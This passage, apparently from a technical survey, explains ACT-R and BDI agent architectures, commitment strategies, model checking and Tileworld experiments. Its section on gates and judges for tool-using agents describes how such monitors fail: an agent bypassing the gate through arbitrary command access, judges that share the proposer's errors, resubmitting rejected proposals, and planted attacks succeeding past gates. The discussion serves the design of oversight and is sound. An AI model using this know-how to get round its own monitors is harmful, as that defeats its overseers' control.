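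Productions in ACT-R cannot read or change utilities directly, which Laird counts as part of the same "wall" he describes in Soar. An ACT-R agent cannot raise the utility of issuing a refund just because a customer insists on one. It can change that utility only indirectly, by taking actions that lead to rewards.

### Production compilation

ACT-R learns new rules by production compilation, which merges two productions that fire in succession. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a person who has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". At first, one production requests the answer from memory and another types whatever memory returns. Compilation builds the retrieved fact into a new production that types 7 when the word is "vanilla". *Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change* uses this mechanism to model how people form habits.

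In the same way, the support agent could learn to cancel a pending charge without first recalling the shop's policy. Like an overly broad chunk in Soar, the compiled production could remain after the policy changes, but poor rewards would gradually lower its utility. A new production in ACT-R starts with a low utility and gains more each time the agent recreates it. It therefore needs several repetitions before it can compete with the two productions it came from, whereas Soar can use a learned rule at once.

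ACT-R cannot compile two productions into one if the second depends on information that the first requests from the outside world. For example, it cannot merge a production that requests a word from the visual module with one that depends on what the word is. If it did, the system would end up "hallucinating the identity of the word", as Anderson and colleagues put it. An agent that reads B's status from the screen can therefore learn through compilation to act on it faster, but it must still read the screen.

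### What ACT-R's successes show

Researchers judge an ACT-R model by how closely its timing and errors match those of people. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, participants practised for 10 days at recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". They became faster, but stayed slower when the person or place appeared in several sentences. The activation equations reproduced the pattern of response times with a correlation of 0.986.

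A more demanding test used a simulated navy radar screen. Over two days, 16 participants improved from about 12 aircraft identifications in their first six-minute session to about 30 in their last, out of a possible 32. Anderson and colleagues gave an ACT-R model a simplified version of the same instructions, and the model sped up in much the same way. They estimated only two of its parameters from the data, but assumed that it remembered the instructions perfectly, which the participants did not quite do. They also acknowledge that in most tests of psychological models, including their own simpler ones, researchers fit the parameters after seeing the results.

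These results are good evidence about people but weak evidence about the reliability of engineered agents, because an accurate model of a person also makes a person's mistakes. In another experiment, participants guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit up 90% of the time, so the best strategy was to choose it every time and be right 90% of the time. Anderson and colleagues' model would settle at choosing it 86% of the time, as people tend to do, and would be right only about 79% of the time. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* uses an ACT-R model to explain why young children give wrong answers about what one person thinks another believes, so the model succeeds if it makes the same errors as the children.

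ACT-R models can also control complicated equipment. Ritter and colleagues describe one that drives a simulated car, and a later version that predicts how dialling a phone affects the driving. The driving model shows that an agent can do a continuous task with separate modules for seeing, choosing and acting. But it was built to predict when a person's driving gets worse, and it was not compared with a model without separate modules.

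## Belief-desire-intention systems: options, commitments and plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its decisions and keeps to them over many steps, while Soar and ACT-R choose one small step at a time. Programs in Soar or ACT-R can pursue long-term goals, but the programmer has to work out how firmly they should do so, whereas in BDI systems this is part of the design.

A belief-desire-intention agent stores its information about its surroundings as beliefs, the outcomes it favours as desires, and the goals or plans it has committed to as intentions. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) says that a belief store can be as simple as a variable or a database.

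### Why an agent with limited time needs intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the theory behind belief-desire-intention systems to explain how people plan, then worked with two AI researchers to turn it into a design for machines. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time. The longer an agent weighs its options, the more likely it is that something will change and undermine the comparison. Decision theorists usually assumed that an agent had a list of options and could compare them without spending time or effort. Most AI planning programs of the time built a whole plan before acting, on the assumption that the world would not change in the meantime.

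Bratman argues that an agent should settle some questions and then not reopen them. He describes his desire to play basketball in the afternoon as "merely a potential influencer of my conduct", which has to compete with his other desires (quoted in the lecture slides of Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013). Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, and he normally does not weigh the pros and cons again.

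An intention also directs the agent's later reasoning. An agent that has decided to read a certain book must next decide whether to borrow it or buy it. The intention rules out conflicting options too. An agent that plans to pay for the book in cash cannot spend all its cash at lunch, but one that has only decided to buy the book can, because it can still pay by card. Bratman and colleagues therefore expect plans to start out incomplete, with the agent filling in details as it needs them.

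### Filtering options before weighing them

In the 1988 design, two components propose options. A "means-end reasoner" suggests ways to complete plans the agent has already adopted, and an "opportunity analyzer" suggests responses to changes in the environment. A compatibility filter then removes any option that conflicts with existing plans. Deliberation compares the remaining options and produces a new intention.

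In the example of the customer whom a shop charged $40 twice, an agent that already intended to cancel charge B could filter out "refund A", because doing both would leave the customer paying nothing, but only if its filter could detect that conflict. The filter has to run much faster than deliberation to save time, so Bratman and colleagues suggest simple tests, such as whether two actions overlap in time and place. That test would let the refund through, since the agent could cancel B at noon and refund A at one o'clock. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through incompatible options and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones.

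With only a filter, the agent would stick to plans that no longer made sense. The design therefore includes an override, which specifies when the agent should deliberate between an incompatible option and its existing intention.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to replace a faulty display's picture tube, but finds on arrival that the contrast is turned off. This triggers the override, and Rosie turns up the contrast, saving the cost of a tube. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, makes a complicated comparison of repair and replacement, and chooses repair, which is only slightly better. Rosie would have done better to skip the comparison, replace the tube and start its next job.

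They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such cases and bold when it does not. No override can always be right, because the agent would need the result of deliberating to tell whether deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change. Designers have to trade needless reconsideration against missed improvements, and the right balance depends on the consequences of each error. Rosie should be quick to reconsider replacing a tube if tubes are expensive, but should use the spare it brought if the alternative is almost identical. Researchers later tested bold and cautious agents in simulated worlds that changed at different speeds.

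### The interpreter loop

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned these ideas into a program. They considered what an agent should do if the world changes while it is carrying out a decision. Decision theory would have it choose again from the beginning, while a conventional program would run to the end regardless. An agent that stores its chosen course of action can continue with it and reconsider only when something important changes. The main loop in Rao and Georgeff's design has seven steps:

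1. **Generate options.** The option generator reads a queue of new events and returns possible responses. A report of the duplicate charge might produce "refund A" and "cancel B".
2. **Deliberate.** The agent selects the options it will adopt.
3. **Update intentions.** It adds them to its stored intentions.
4. **Execute.** If an intention calls for a basic action now, the agent performs it.
5. **Take in events.** The agent adds any outside events that occurred during the cycle to the queue.
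6. **Drop what has succeeded.** It removes desires it has achieved and intentions it has fulfilled.
7. **Drop what has become impossible.** It removes desires and intentions that it can no longer achieve.

Because the agent carries out a plan one step at a time, it can notice changes between actions. But the order of steps in its cycle means it may notice a change only after acting. If charge B changes just after the agent takes in events, the agent may use the old information in the next cycle.

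Rao and Georgeff present this loop as an idealisation. Taken literally, it requires the agent to work out everything that follows from its beliefs, which no program can do in general. Their working systems, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor dMARS, store only simple facts about the current state of the world. They use plans that people wrote beforehand, and represent each intention as a stack of plans, each serving the one beneath it.

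### An AgentSpeak plan

Rao later condensed the main ideas of these systems into a programming language, AgentSpeak. A support agent's library might include two plans for the duplicate charge:

```
+!fix_duplicate(Order)
    : settled(Order, A) & pending(Order, B) & cancellations_working
    <- cancel(B);
       !tell_customer(Order).

+!fix_duplicate(Order)
    : settled(Order, A) & pending(Order, B)
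    <- !confirm_card(Order);
       refund(A);
       !tell_customer(Order).
```

The first line of each plan is its triggering event, here a new goal to fix a duplicate. The part after the colon is the context condition, which must match the agent's beliefs. The part after the arrow is the body, a sequence of actions and subgoals. An exclamation mark in the body introduces a subgoal, for which the agent has to find another plan. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables.

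When the goal arises, the interpreter finds every plan with a matching trigger. It then discards those whose context conditions are false and selects one of the rest. By default, Jason, a widely used interpreter for AgentSpeak, selects the first remaining plan in the order the programmer wrote them. Here the programmer put cancellation first because it is quicker than a refund. The Soar agent reached the same preference by simulating both remedies, but the AgentSpeak agent does not compare them.

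Suppose the shop's cancellation service is down. Only the second plan is suitable, so the agent adopts it and asks the customer whether the card they paid with is still valid. While the agent waits for a reply, charge B lapses because the shop has not collected the money and the bank releases the hold. The customer has now paid exactly once, which is the right result. Then the customer replies that the card is valid.

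The next step in the plan is to refund A. Standard AgentSpeak checks a context condition when it selects a plan, but not before each later step, so the agent issues the refund even though B is no longer pending. The customer ends up with the goods and $40 too much. In Soar, a proposal that depended on B being pending would have disappeared when B lapsed.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

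The loop in *BDI Agents* drops intentions that the agent has fulfilled, but whether that would prevent the refund depends on what the agent has committed to and when it may give up. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) describes commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three commitment strategies that differ in these conditions.

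A **blindly committed** agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A **single-minded** agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An **open-minded** agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or the outcome is no longer one of its goals.

In their logic, φ is the intended outcome and ◊φ means that φ will be true at some point. "Optional ◊φ" means that at least one possible future leads to φ, and U means "until". Leaving out the parts that are the same for all three, the definitions are:

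Blind: INTEND(◊φ) U BEL(φ)

Single-minded: INTEND(◊φ) U [BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◊φ)]

Open-minded: INTEND(◊φ) U [BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◊φ)]

BEL, GOAL and INTEND mark what the agent believes, has as a goal and intends. The outcome φ can be either an action, such as refunding A, or a condition, such as the customer having only one live charge. Rao and Georgeff call these commitments to means and to ends. The difference decides what happens after B lapses:

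| Strategy | Committed to refunding A | Committed to leaving one live charge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Refunds A, so the customer gets $40 too much | Stops, because it has the right result |
| Single-minded | Refunds A, because this is still possible, so the customer gets $40 too much | Stops, because it has the right result |
| Open-minded | Stops if refunding A is no longer a goal; otherwise refunds A and the customer gets $40 too much | Stops, because it has the right result |

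The single-minded agent makes the same mistake as the blind one because the refund is still possible after the lapse, though no longer necessary. The open-minded agent avoids the mistake only if some other part of the program removes the goal of refunding A when B lapses. If the agent is committed to the end rather than to the refund, all three strategies work, as long as the agent learns of the lapse and infers that only one live charge remains.

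The strategies differ more in other situations. If the customer's bank will never accept the refund, a blind agent committed to refunding A keeps trying after the other two could give up. If a manager decides to let the customer keep $40 of store credit instead, the refund is still possible, so a single-minded agent continues with it while an open-minded one can stop. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. An agent using it can change its goals but will not reconsider a method it has committed to, so it could still refund A after B had lapsed.

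Single-mindedness is useful when replanning takes a lot of computation and the original plan still works. Rao and Georgeff used it in OASIS, an air-traffic system under trial at Sydney airport in 1995. The part that decides the landing order keeps to its sequence until it believes either that all the aircraft have landed or that the next one cannot arrive at its assigned time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still land on schedule, it does not recalculate the sequence.

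An AgentSpeak programmer can commit an agent to an end with a pattern from University of Liverpool lecture slides. The programmer adds a plan that does nothing if the goal already holds, and ends each of the other plans with a test that the goal has been achieved. One more plan responds to the belief that the goal is true by cancelling any remaining attempts. If the goal is "one live charge remains" and B lapses, the agent would cancel the refund. Even when nothing lapses, the closing test catches cases in which every step ran without an error but the customer's account is still wrong.

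### Reconsideration as a separate decision

Reconsideration is the decision whether to keep, change or drop an intention. The agent first decides whether to reopen the earlier choice, and if it does, it may reach the same answer. An agent can also complete every step of a plan without an error when it should have stopped halfway, as in the unnecessary refund. If it reconsiders only after an action fails, it would never notice that mistake.

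In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge describe a control loop that decides in a separate step whether to reconsider the agent's intentions. The agent observes the world and updates its beliefs, then calls a function named "reconsider". If the function returns "true", the agent generates options, chooses its intentions again and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. If it returns "false", the agent skips these steps and performs the next action in its current plan.

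This saves time only if the function takes much less computation than the deliberation it controls. Schut and Wooldridge demonstrate such a function in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. The function divides the average distance to a location on the grid by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since the agent last deliberated. The agent keeps going if its target is closer than the result, and deliberates otherwise. With an average distance of 12 squares and three new holes, the threshold is 4, so an agent 3 squares from its target continues and one 6 squares away deliberates. The more holes have appeared, the more likely it is that one of them is closer than the target.

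The rule requires an estimate of how quickly the world changes. Schut and Wooldridge gave their agent this rate and assumed it stayed constant, which they acknowledge is demanding. A support agent may not need such an estimate. Before issuing a refund, it could count the live charges on the order, which takes one lookup and would have prevented the mistake.

*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes a robot, Milou, with separate components for navigating and for reconsidering where to go. Milou has to collect potato crisps from two rooms in a factory and take them to a laboratory. A BDI component decides where Milou should go next, and a navigation system plans and follows the route. The navigation system continually reports, as numbers between 0 and 1, how far it has achieved the current goal and how well its route suits that goal.

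In a simulated run, Milou finds the main door to the first room closed. The second number drops to 0, then rises to only 0.2 when the navigation system finds another route through a cluttered corridor. The BDI component reconsiders and sends Milou to the other room first. When Milou returns, the door is still closed and the number drops again. The BDI component reconsiders, but no other room is left to visit, so it keeps the intention and Milou takes the corridor.

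The navigation system can change the route but not the destination. The BDI component waits briefly before responding to a low number, which gives the navigation system time to solve the problem itself. But that number is the BDI component's only information about the surroundings, so it cannot detect an opportunity such as a shortcut through a newly opened door. Parsons and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility study, and at that point they had run this example only in simulation.

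### Unchecked beliefs and judgments made in advance

BDI systems separate wanting, committing and acting. In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic, an agent can have conflicting desires, but its goals must be consistent and it must believe it can achieve them. It can intend only what is already one of its goals. An agent that intends a basic action will attempt it, but the environment determines whether it succeeds.

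The logic also separates what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. An agent that intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this will hurt, does not therefore intend the pain. The distinction is sensible, but it limits what an overseer can learn from a list of intentions. If an agent intended to refund A and believed that the customer would then pay nothing, its intentions would include the refund but not the shop's loss.

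All these parts use the same beliefs, much as Soar's rules share one working memory. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, explain that a BDI agent's belief revision function checks whether new information logically conflicts with what the agent already believes, not whether it is true. Suppose the agent accepts a false report from the payment system that B has lapsed. An agent committed to leaving one live charge would stop, and the customer would still be paying twice. An agent blindly committed to refunding A would still refund it, which happens to be the right result. Committing to ends therefore protects against unnecessary actions, but it makes the agent more dependent on accurate information about whether it has succeeded.

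The same dependence appears in a theorem that Rao and Georgeff prove about blind commitment. They assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention, and a blindly committed agent can give one up only by believing that it has succeeded, so the agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. To prove that it actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, which they acknowledge is often difficult for real agents to satisfy. If a bank will never accept a refund, a blindly committed agent can give up its intention to make the refund only by coming to believe, falsely, that the refund went through.

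Much of the judgment in a BDI system takes place before the agent runs. Agiollo and Omicini point out that most such systems use predetermined plans rather than working out new ones. In OASIS, an aircraft could reach the airport at its assigned time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but Rao and Georgeff report that the plan library contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. The programmers had left out the wasteful ones, so the agents never had to reject them.

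An overseer can therefore read all the plans before the agent uses any of them, and ask the author to remove a bad one. Rao and Georgeff consider it an advantage that programmers can add a plan for a new situation without changing existing ones. But the new plan does not inherit the restrictions in the old ones, so the programmer has to repeat them, as with productions in ACT-R.

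## What can be proved when a separate part judges

A designer can route every action through a judge instead of repeating a restriction in every plan. If the judge is a sound checker, meaning code that never accepts a proposal that violates its constraints, a short proof shows that the agent never violates those constraints, however bad its proposals are.

### The guarantee for a sound checker

Suppose an online shop has charged a customer twice, and charge A has settled but charge B is still pending. A gate in front of the shop's payment system enforces two constraints: no refund of a pending charge, and no reversal of both charges. The gate keeps a list of the actions it has approved, and it approves a proposed action only if the list would still satisfy both constraints with that action added.

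The proof is by induction on the list of actions. The list starts empty, so it violates no constraints. Suppose it still violates none after some number of actions, and the agent proposes another. If the gate accepts the proposal, the longer list satisfies the constraints, because the gate checks this before accepting. If the gate rejects it, the action isn't executed and the list stays the same. The list therefore satisfies the constraints after every proposal.

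This argument holds for any source of proposals, whether a good language model, a bad one or a random number generator.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a general version for agents that use tools, and also works out which constraints a gate can enforce. Every violation must happen at a definite moment that the gate can detect from the actions so far. "Never refund a pending charge" meets this condition. A gate can't enforce "Always tell the customer about a refund", because the agent could always send the message later. Blocking the refund in advance would obstruct an agent that was going to send the message. The shop could instead require the agent to do nothing else after a refund until it has sent the message. A gate can enforce that rule, though the agent might then do nothing at all and never send the message.

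The guarantee does not include success, since a gate that blocks every action is also sound. If the agent keeps proposing "refund B", the gate will keep rejecting it while the customer goes on paying twice, and the proof gives no reason to expect that the agent will ever make an acceptable proposal.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers only the constraints the shop wrote down. If the shop had written down only the ban on refunding pending charges, the agent could cancel B and then refund A, and both steps would pass.

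*Tether* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing written policies on agents, calls writing a realistic policy tedious and error-prone. It therefore lets users state what the policy should achieve, such as keeping secret data away from the agent, and then prove that the policy achieves it over action sequences of any length. A language model writes the proof and Lean, a proof-checking program, checks it. Lean is itself a sound checker for the model's proposals, so it rejects wrong proofs and they do no harm. But a person still has to think of the property to prove, so the proofs won't reveal that the agent can reverse both charges unless someone thinks to check for it.

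Software also cannot always find such gaps. Ray shows that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down, and rules can test them for zero, no program can decide for every policy whether that policy would ever block anything. The problem is solvable in a narrower language that still covers spending caps, quotas and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

The checker's information must also be accurate when the call runs. B may be pending when the checker reads its status but settled a second later, when the call arrives. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model reads the whole history and proposes a tool call, but the code that judges the call reads only a small set of records extracted from the history and the call. The call runs if and only if the code allows it. The same records always give the same verdict, so an error in the records that causes a wrong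 verdict will cause it every time.

Some constraints depend on facts that aren't in any dependable record. Ray's example is an assistant that must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check whether a recipient is on the list, but a judge has to decide whether a paragraph contains personal information, and that judge can make mistakes.

Finally, the agent must have no way to bypass the gate. If it can also run arbitrary commands on a machine that stores the payment password, the gate doesn't guarantee anything about refunds.

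In *Agenra* (2026), every tool call passes through a core whose properties the designers proved in Lean, and the core uses up any required approval before the tool runs. The proof does not cover the Python code that carries the calls, the scanners that classify data, the behaviour of the external tools or the people who give approvals, so the designers still have to trust them. The core checks that an approval exists, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

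### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Where no sound checker is available, the quality of the proposals matters again. Suppose that a proposer is right 70% of the time and that a judge accepts 90% of the right proposals. How much the judge helps depends on its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong proposals it lets through. Out of 100 proposals, 70 are right and 30 are wrong, so the results are:

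| False acceptance rate | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 63 | 6 | 91% |
| 60% | 63 | 18 | 78% |
| 90% | 63 | 27 | 70% |

In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the judge accepts and *f* the false acceptance rate, the share of accepted proposals that are right is

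*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The share of accepted proposals that are right is independent of *p* only when *f* is zero, which is the sound checker's guarantee again. With a false acceptance rate of 20%, a proposer that was right only 30% of the time would lower that share from 91% to 66%. A judge that accepts right and wrong proposals equally often, as in the last row, doesn't raise the share at all and rejects some right proposals.

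The relevant false acceptance rate is the judge's rate on the mistakes this particular proposer makes. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong proposals when its errors are independent of the proposer's. Now suppose that half of the proposer's mistakes come from something the judge gets wrong in the same way, such as an outdated record that shows B as pending. The judge accepts all of those and 20% of the rest, so its false acceptance rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%. That moves it from the second row of the table to the third, although the judge is no worse on the mistakes it doesn't share. How much language models' errors overlap has to be determined by experiment.

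The benefit of a second judge also depends on how much its errors overlap with the first judge's. If two judges each miss 20% of wrong proposals, their errors are independent, and the gate blocks whatever either one flags, 4% of wrong proposals get through. But Ray points out that the share can lie anywhere between the extremes that the overlap allows, which here are 0% and 20%. If both judges miss exactly the same proposals, the second catches nothing new and may still block good proposals that the first would have accepted.

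Ray also proves that the information available to a judge limits how well it can trade missed violations against blocked good actions. Combining judges that use only the same information cannot beat this limit. Extra information can move the limit, but a judge benefits only if it can use that information. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than 50% at telling which one was unauthorised. When the judges could also see where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 97%, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 56%, and a half-billion-parameter model stayed at 50%.

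Small error rates add up over a long task. If 30% of proposals are wrong and the judge accepts 20% of those, each step has a 6% chance of executing a wrong action. Over ten independent steps, the chance of at least one wrong action is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. If the judge instead accepts 60% of wrong proposals, the chance is about 86%. Resubmitting rejected proposals also raises the risk. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong proposal each time, an agent that submits it three times has about a 49% chance of getting it accepted.

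In practice, an agent's steps are rarely independent, because a rejection can change what the agent proposes next. Ray tested two gates by running 389 tasks containing planted attacks with and without a gate. One gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. A judge's error rates on a fixed list of examples are therefore not enough to determine how safe the whole agent will be.

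A designer can set a judge's threshold with a statistical method that guarantees an average miss rate, provided that future violations resemble those in the calibration data. When Ray tried this with 23 judges and a target miss rate of 5%, every judge blocked everything. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the method needs at least 19 violations to certify 5% without blocking everything, and each test calibrated on only about half of the 35 in the data. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable requests.

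### Checking a belief-desire-intention program in advance

A gate judges actions one at a time while the agent runs. Model checking examines the agent's program beforehand, by exploring every possible run and testing whether a stated property holds in each. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies model checking to programs in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention language similar to AgentSpeak.

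The checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's program itself rather than a simplified model of it. Whenever the agent could receive different information, AJPF follows every possibility. In Dennis's example, a robot may or may not perceive an obstacle, and may or may not perceive a path. AJPF tries all four combinations and can establish that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop.

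In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied the method to road convoys, in which automated vehicles follow a leader with a human driver. They verified, among other properties, that if a vehicle never believes it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts changing lane to join. Checking the agent took around 12 hours. The program they checked is the one that makes the decisions in their simulator and in the vehicle they were developing.

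The property concerns what the agent believes and chooses, so it still holds if a faulty radio produces a false agreement and the vehicle starts to change lane as a result. Dennis and colleagues deliberately replace the claim □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (□ means "always" and B means "the agent believes"). They do this because no one can explore every way the world might behave, but the agent's program has a finite number of choices.

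Proving a conclusion about the world requires explicit assumptions. For a simulated rescue robot, AJPF showed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of a small grid. If its sensors and motors also work correctly and the person stays still, the robot will find the person. The proof fails if the person can move, because the two could keep missing each other.

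Even when the check leaves out the outside world, the number of states grows quickly. Dennis and colleagues checked that the agent in a satellite program would eventually believe it was holding its position, given that its manoeuvres worked and no thruster failed. The check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds. They then allowed reports of failure from any of three thrusters, and checked that if planning succeeded, the agent would eventually believe either that it was holding its position or that a thruster was broken. This check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour 19 minutes. Kamali and colleagues could not feasibly check a whole convoy in AJPF, so they built a model by hand and used another tool to check the convoy's timing and coordination on it.

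Dennis and colleagues had already tested the satellite program in simulation and on physical hardware, but model checking exposed cases the program did not handle, such as a thruster that breaks again after a successful repair. They added plans for these cases.

Translating a rule into logic leaves room for error, as does writing a gate's constraints. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues used one formula for three aviation rules, including a duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. The formula requires that whenever the agent believes an intruding aircraft is near, it eventually switches to emergency avoidance. They argue that this is enough because the agent has no other means of avoiding a collision. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and the formula relies on the route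 planner and flight controls to avoid the collision.

Model checking can prove that an agent will eventually do something, which a gate cannot enforce. Kamali and colleagues also verified that once a vehicle gets the agreement it asked for, it will eventually start changing lane if it is not already in the correct one. They could prove this because they had the whole program that makes it happen. A gate works with an unknown proposer, so it can only prevent actions.

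### Soar and ACT-R in a form that a checker can read

Proofs about Soar and ACT-R programs are less developed, partly because numbers and learning influence their behavior. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) gave ACT-R a mathematical definition and an exact translation into a logic-based programming language. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have translated ACT-R models into timed automata to search for deadlocks, and that a 2025 framework automatically translates Soar agents for the model checker nuXmv.

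In their own 2026 study, they wrote three small programs in both architectures: one that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, one that recalls sentences, and one that measures out water with two jugs. They then translated all of them by hand into the form nuXmv reads, which they found tedious and error-prone even for programs this small. They did not run the checker, so the study shows that such programs can be written in a checkable form, but not that the programs are correct.

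They also left out Soar's chunking and ACT-R's utility learning and activation, which affects what a later proof could mean. The ACT-R version of the eating program gives eating a higher utility so that it comes before drinking. A translation that always puts eating first would miss the cases where noise reverses the order. A safer translation would let any matching production fire, but then the checker could not confirm the order. In Soar, a proof about the agent's current rules does not automatically cover rules it later learns through chunking.

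Language models might take over the tedious work of translating an agent into a model checker's language. Ganeriwala and colleagues had ChatGPT translate a counting program between Soar and ACT-R, six times in each direction. The initial syntax error rates were 67% into Soar and 72% into ACT-R, but all the translations worked after an average of 2.5 and 2.2 rounds, respectively, of prompting and human correction. The study used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, which are now old, so current models would probably make fewer such errors. However, it did not test translation into a model checker's language.

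The main difficulty is that a bad translation may still run, whereas Lean can reject a bad proof written by a model. Fewer syntax errors would not remove this difficulty. If the translation drops the ban on refunding pending charges, a model checker will check the wrong program and could verify a property that the real agent violates.

### When a language model supplies the beliefs or the plans

The sound checker's guarantee still holds in full if the language model only makes proposals, because the proof doesn't depend on the proposer. The guarantee weakens if the model also supplies the facts the checker uses. For example, a checker that reads the model's summary of the case instead of the payment record may approve a forbidden refund.

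Proofs from AJPF cover every combination of the beliefs included in the check, whether or not those beliefs are true. They therefore remain valid if a language model turns a customer's email into the belief "customer accepts store credit", even if it has misread the email. Showing that the belief is true is harder. An engineer can often measure a sensor's failure rate, but a model's misreadings depend on the wording of the email, which the customer chooses.

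Some designs also let the model decide whether a plan applies. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which stores beliefs and plan conditions as ordinary sentences and uses a language-inference model to decide whether the beliefs satisfy a condition. AJPF's proofs, however, depend on exact tests. If the model accepts "the payment should have cleared by now" as meaning that B has settled, the agent may follow a plan whose condition its own beliefs don't satisfy.

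Proof is harder when a language model writes the plans, because a proof about an agent's program does not cover that program with a new plan added. The designer would have to check the agent again each time, and a 12-hour check is too slow when a customer is waiting for a reply. Agiollo and Omicini observe that most language models in belief-desire-intention systems write their plans as text, which is difficult to verify, and that getting them to produce valid plans in a formal language is still an open problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study that had model-checked plans on the scale of realistic long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. If a language model verifies the plan instead, the judge is again imperfect, and the survey warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it.

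Proofs that something will eventually happen are most at risk. If the plans were fixed and the payment system responded as expected, the shop could prove that the customer will end up paying exactly once. With a language model writing the plans, the shop could still prove that the agent never reverses both charges, provided that the gate works and its records are accurate.

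## How classical agents performed in experiments and in the field

A proof can show that an agent never breaks a rule, but not how much useful work it does. To measure that, researchers built simulated worlds in which they could change one part of an agent and keep the rest the same. A few organisations also used classical agents in the field, where they could control much less.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

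In Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990, an agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear during the run, so a hole may be gone before the agent reaches it. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the task in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) to test how firmly an agent should keep to its plans. They left out the tiles, so the agent scored by reaching a hole.

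The experiments measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. They varied how many steps the world took for each step of the agent, and how many steps the agent spent making a plan. A bold agent finishes each plan before making another, while a cautious agent keeps stopping to replan. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took many steps. Cautious agents did better when planning took few steps and the world changed quickly.

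Schut and Wooldridge later ran a similar comparison on a 20 × 20 grid, with 25 trials of 15,000 steps. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 world steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the rate of change reached about 28, and the cautious agent did better after that. At a rate of 28, a hole lasts for 9 to 34 of the agent's steps, and a new one appears every 2 to 9. A trip between two random squares takes about nine steps, so a bold agent will sometimes walk to a hole that no longer exists or ignore a closer one that has just opened.

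Planning time slows the cautious agent most, because it replans before every move. If each plan takes four steps to make, the agent moves only a fifth of the time. A bold agent that makes one plan for a nine-step trip moves about 70% of the time.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested commitment in a richer Tileworld. The agent had to maintain its fuel supply, could stockpile tiles, and earned more when a tile's shape matched the hole. It used the filter that Bratman, Israel and Pollack had proposed, which screens out options that conflict with existing plans. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of each combination (7,854 in total).

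The most committed agent had a higher average effectiveness than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was small, at most about 0.1, and was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. In a slow world, filtering helps little because few new options arise and the agent has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating hurts performance more, so filtering helps more. At still higher rates, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so missing a good one hurts performance more and the benefit of filtering shrinks. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further gain.

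The cautious agent never did best in Pollack's experiment, but it did in Schut and Wooldridge's when the world changed quickly. The most likely explanation is the time spent deliberating. Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did best when replanning took no time, while Pollack's least committed agent interrupted its work to weigh every change it noticed. The two studies also used different tasks and ways of reconsidering, so their rates of change are not directly comparable.

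### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

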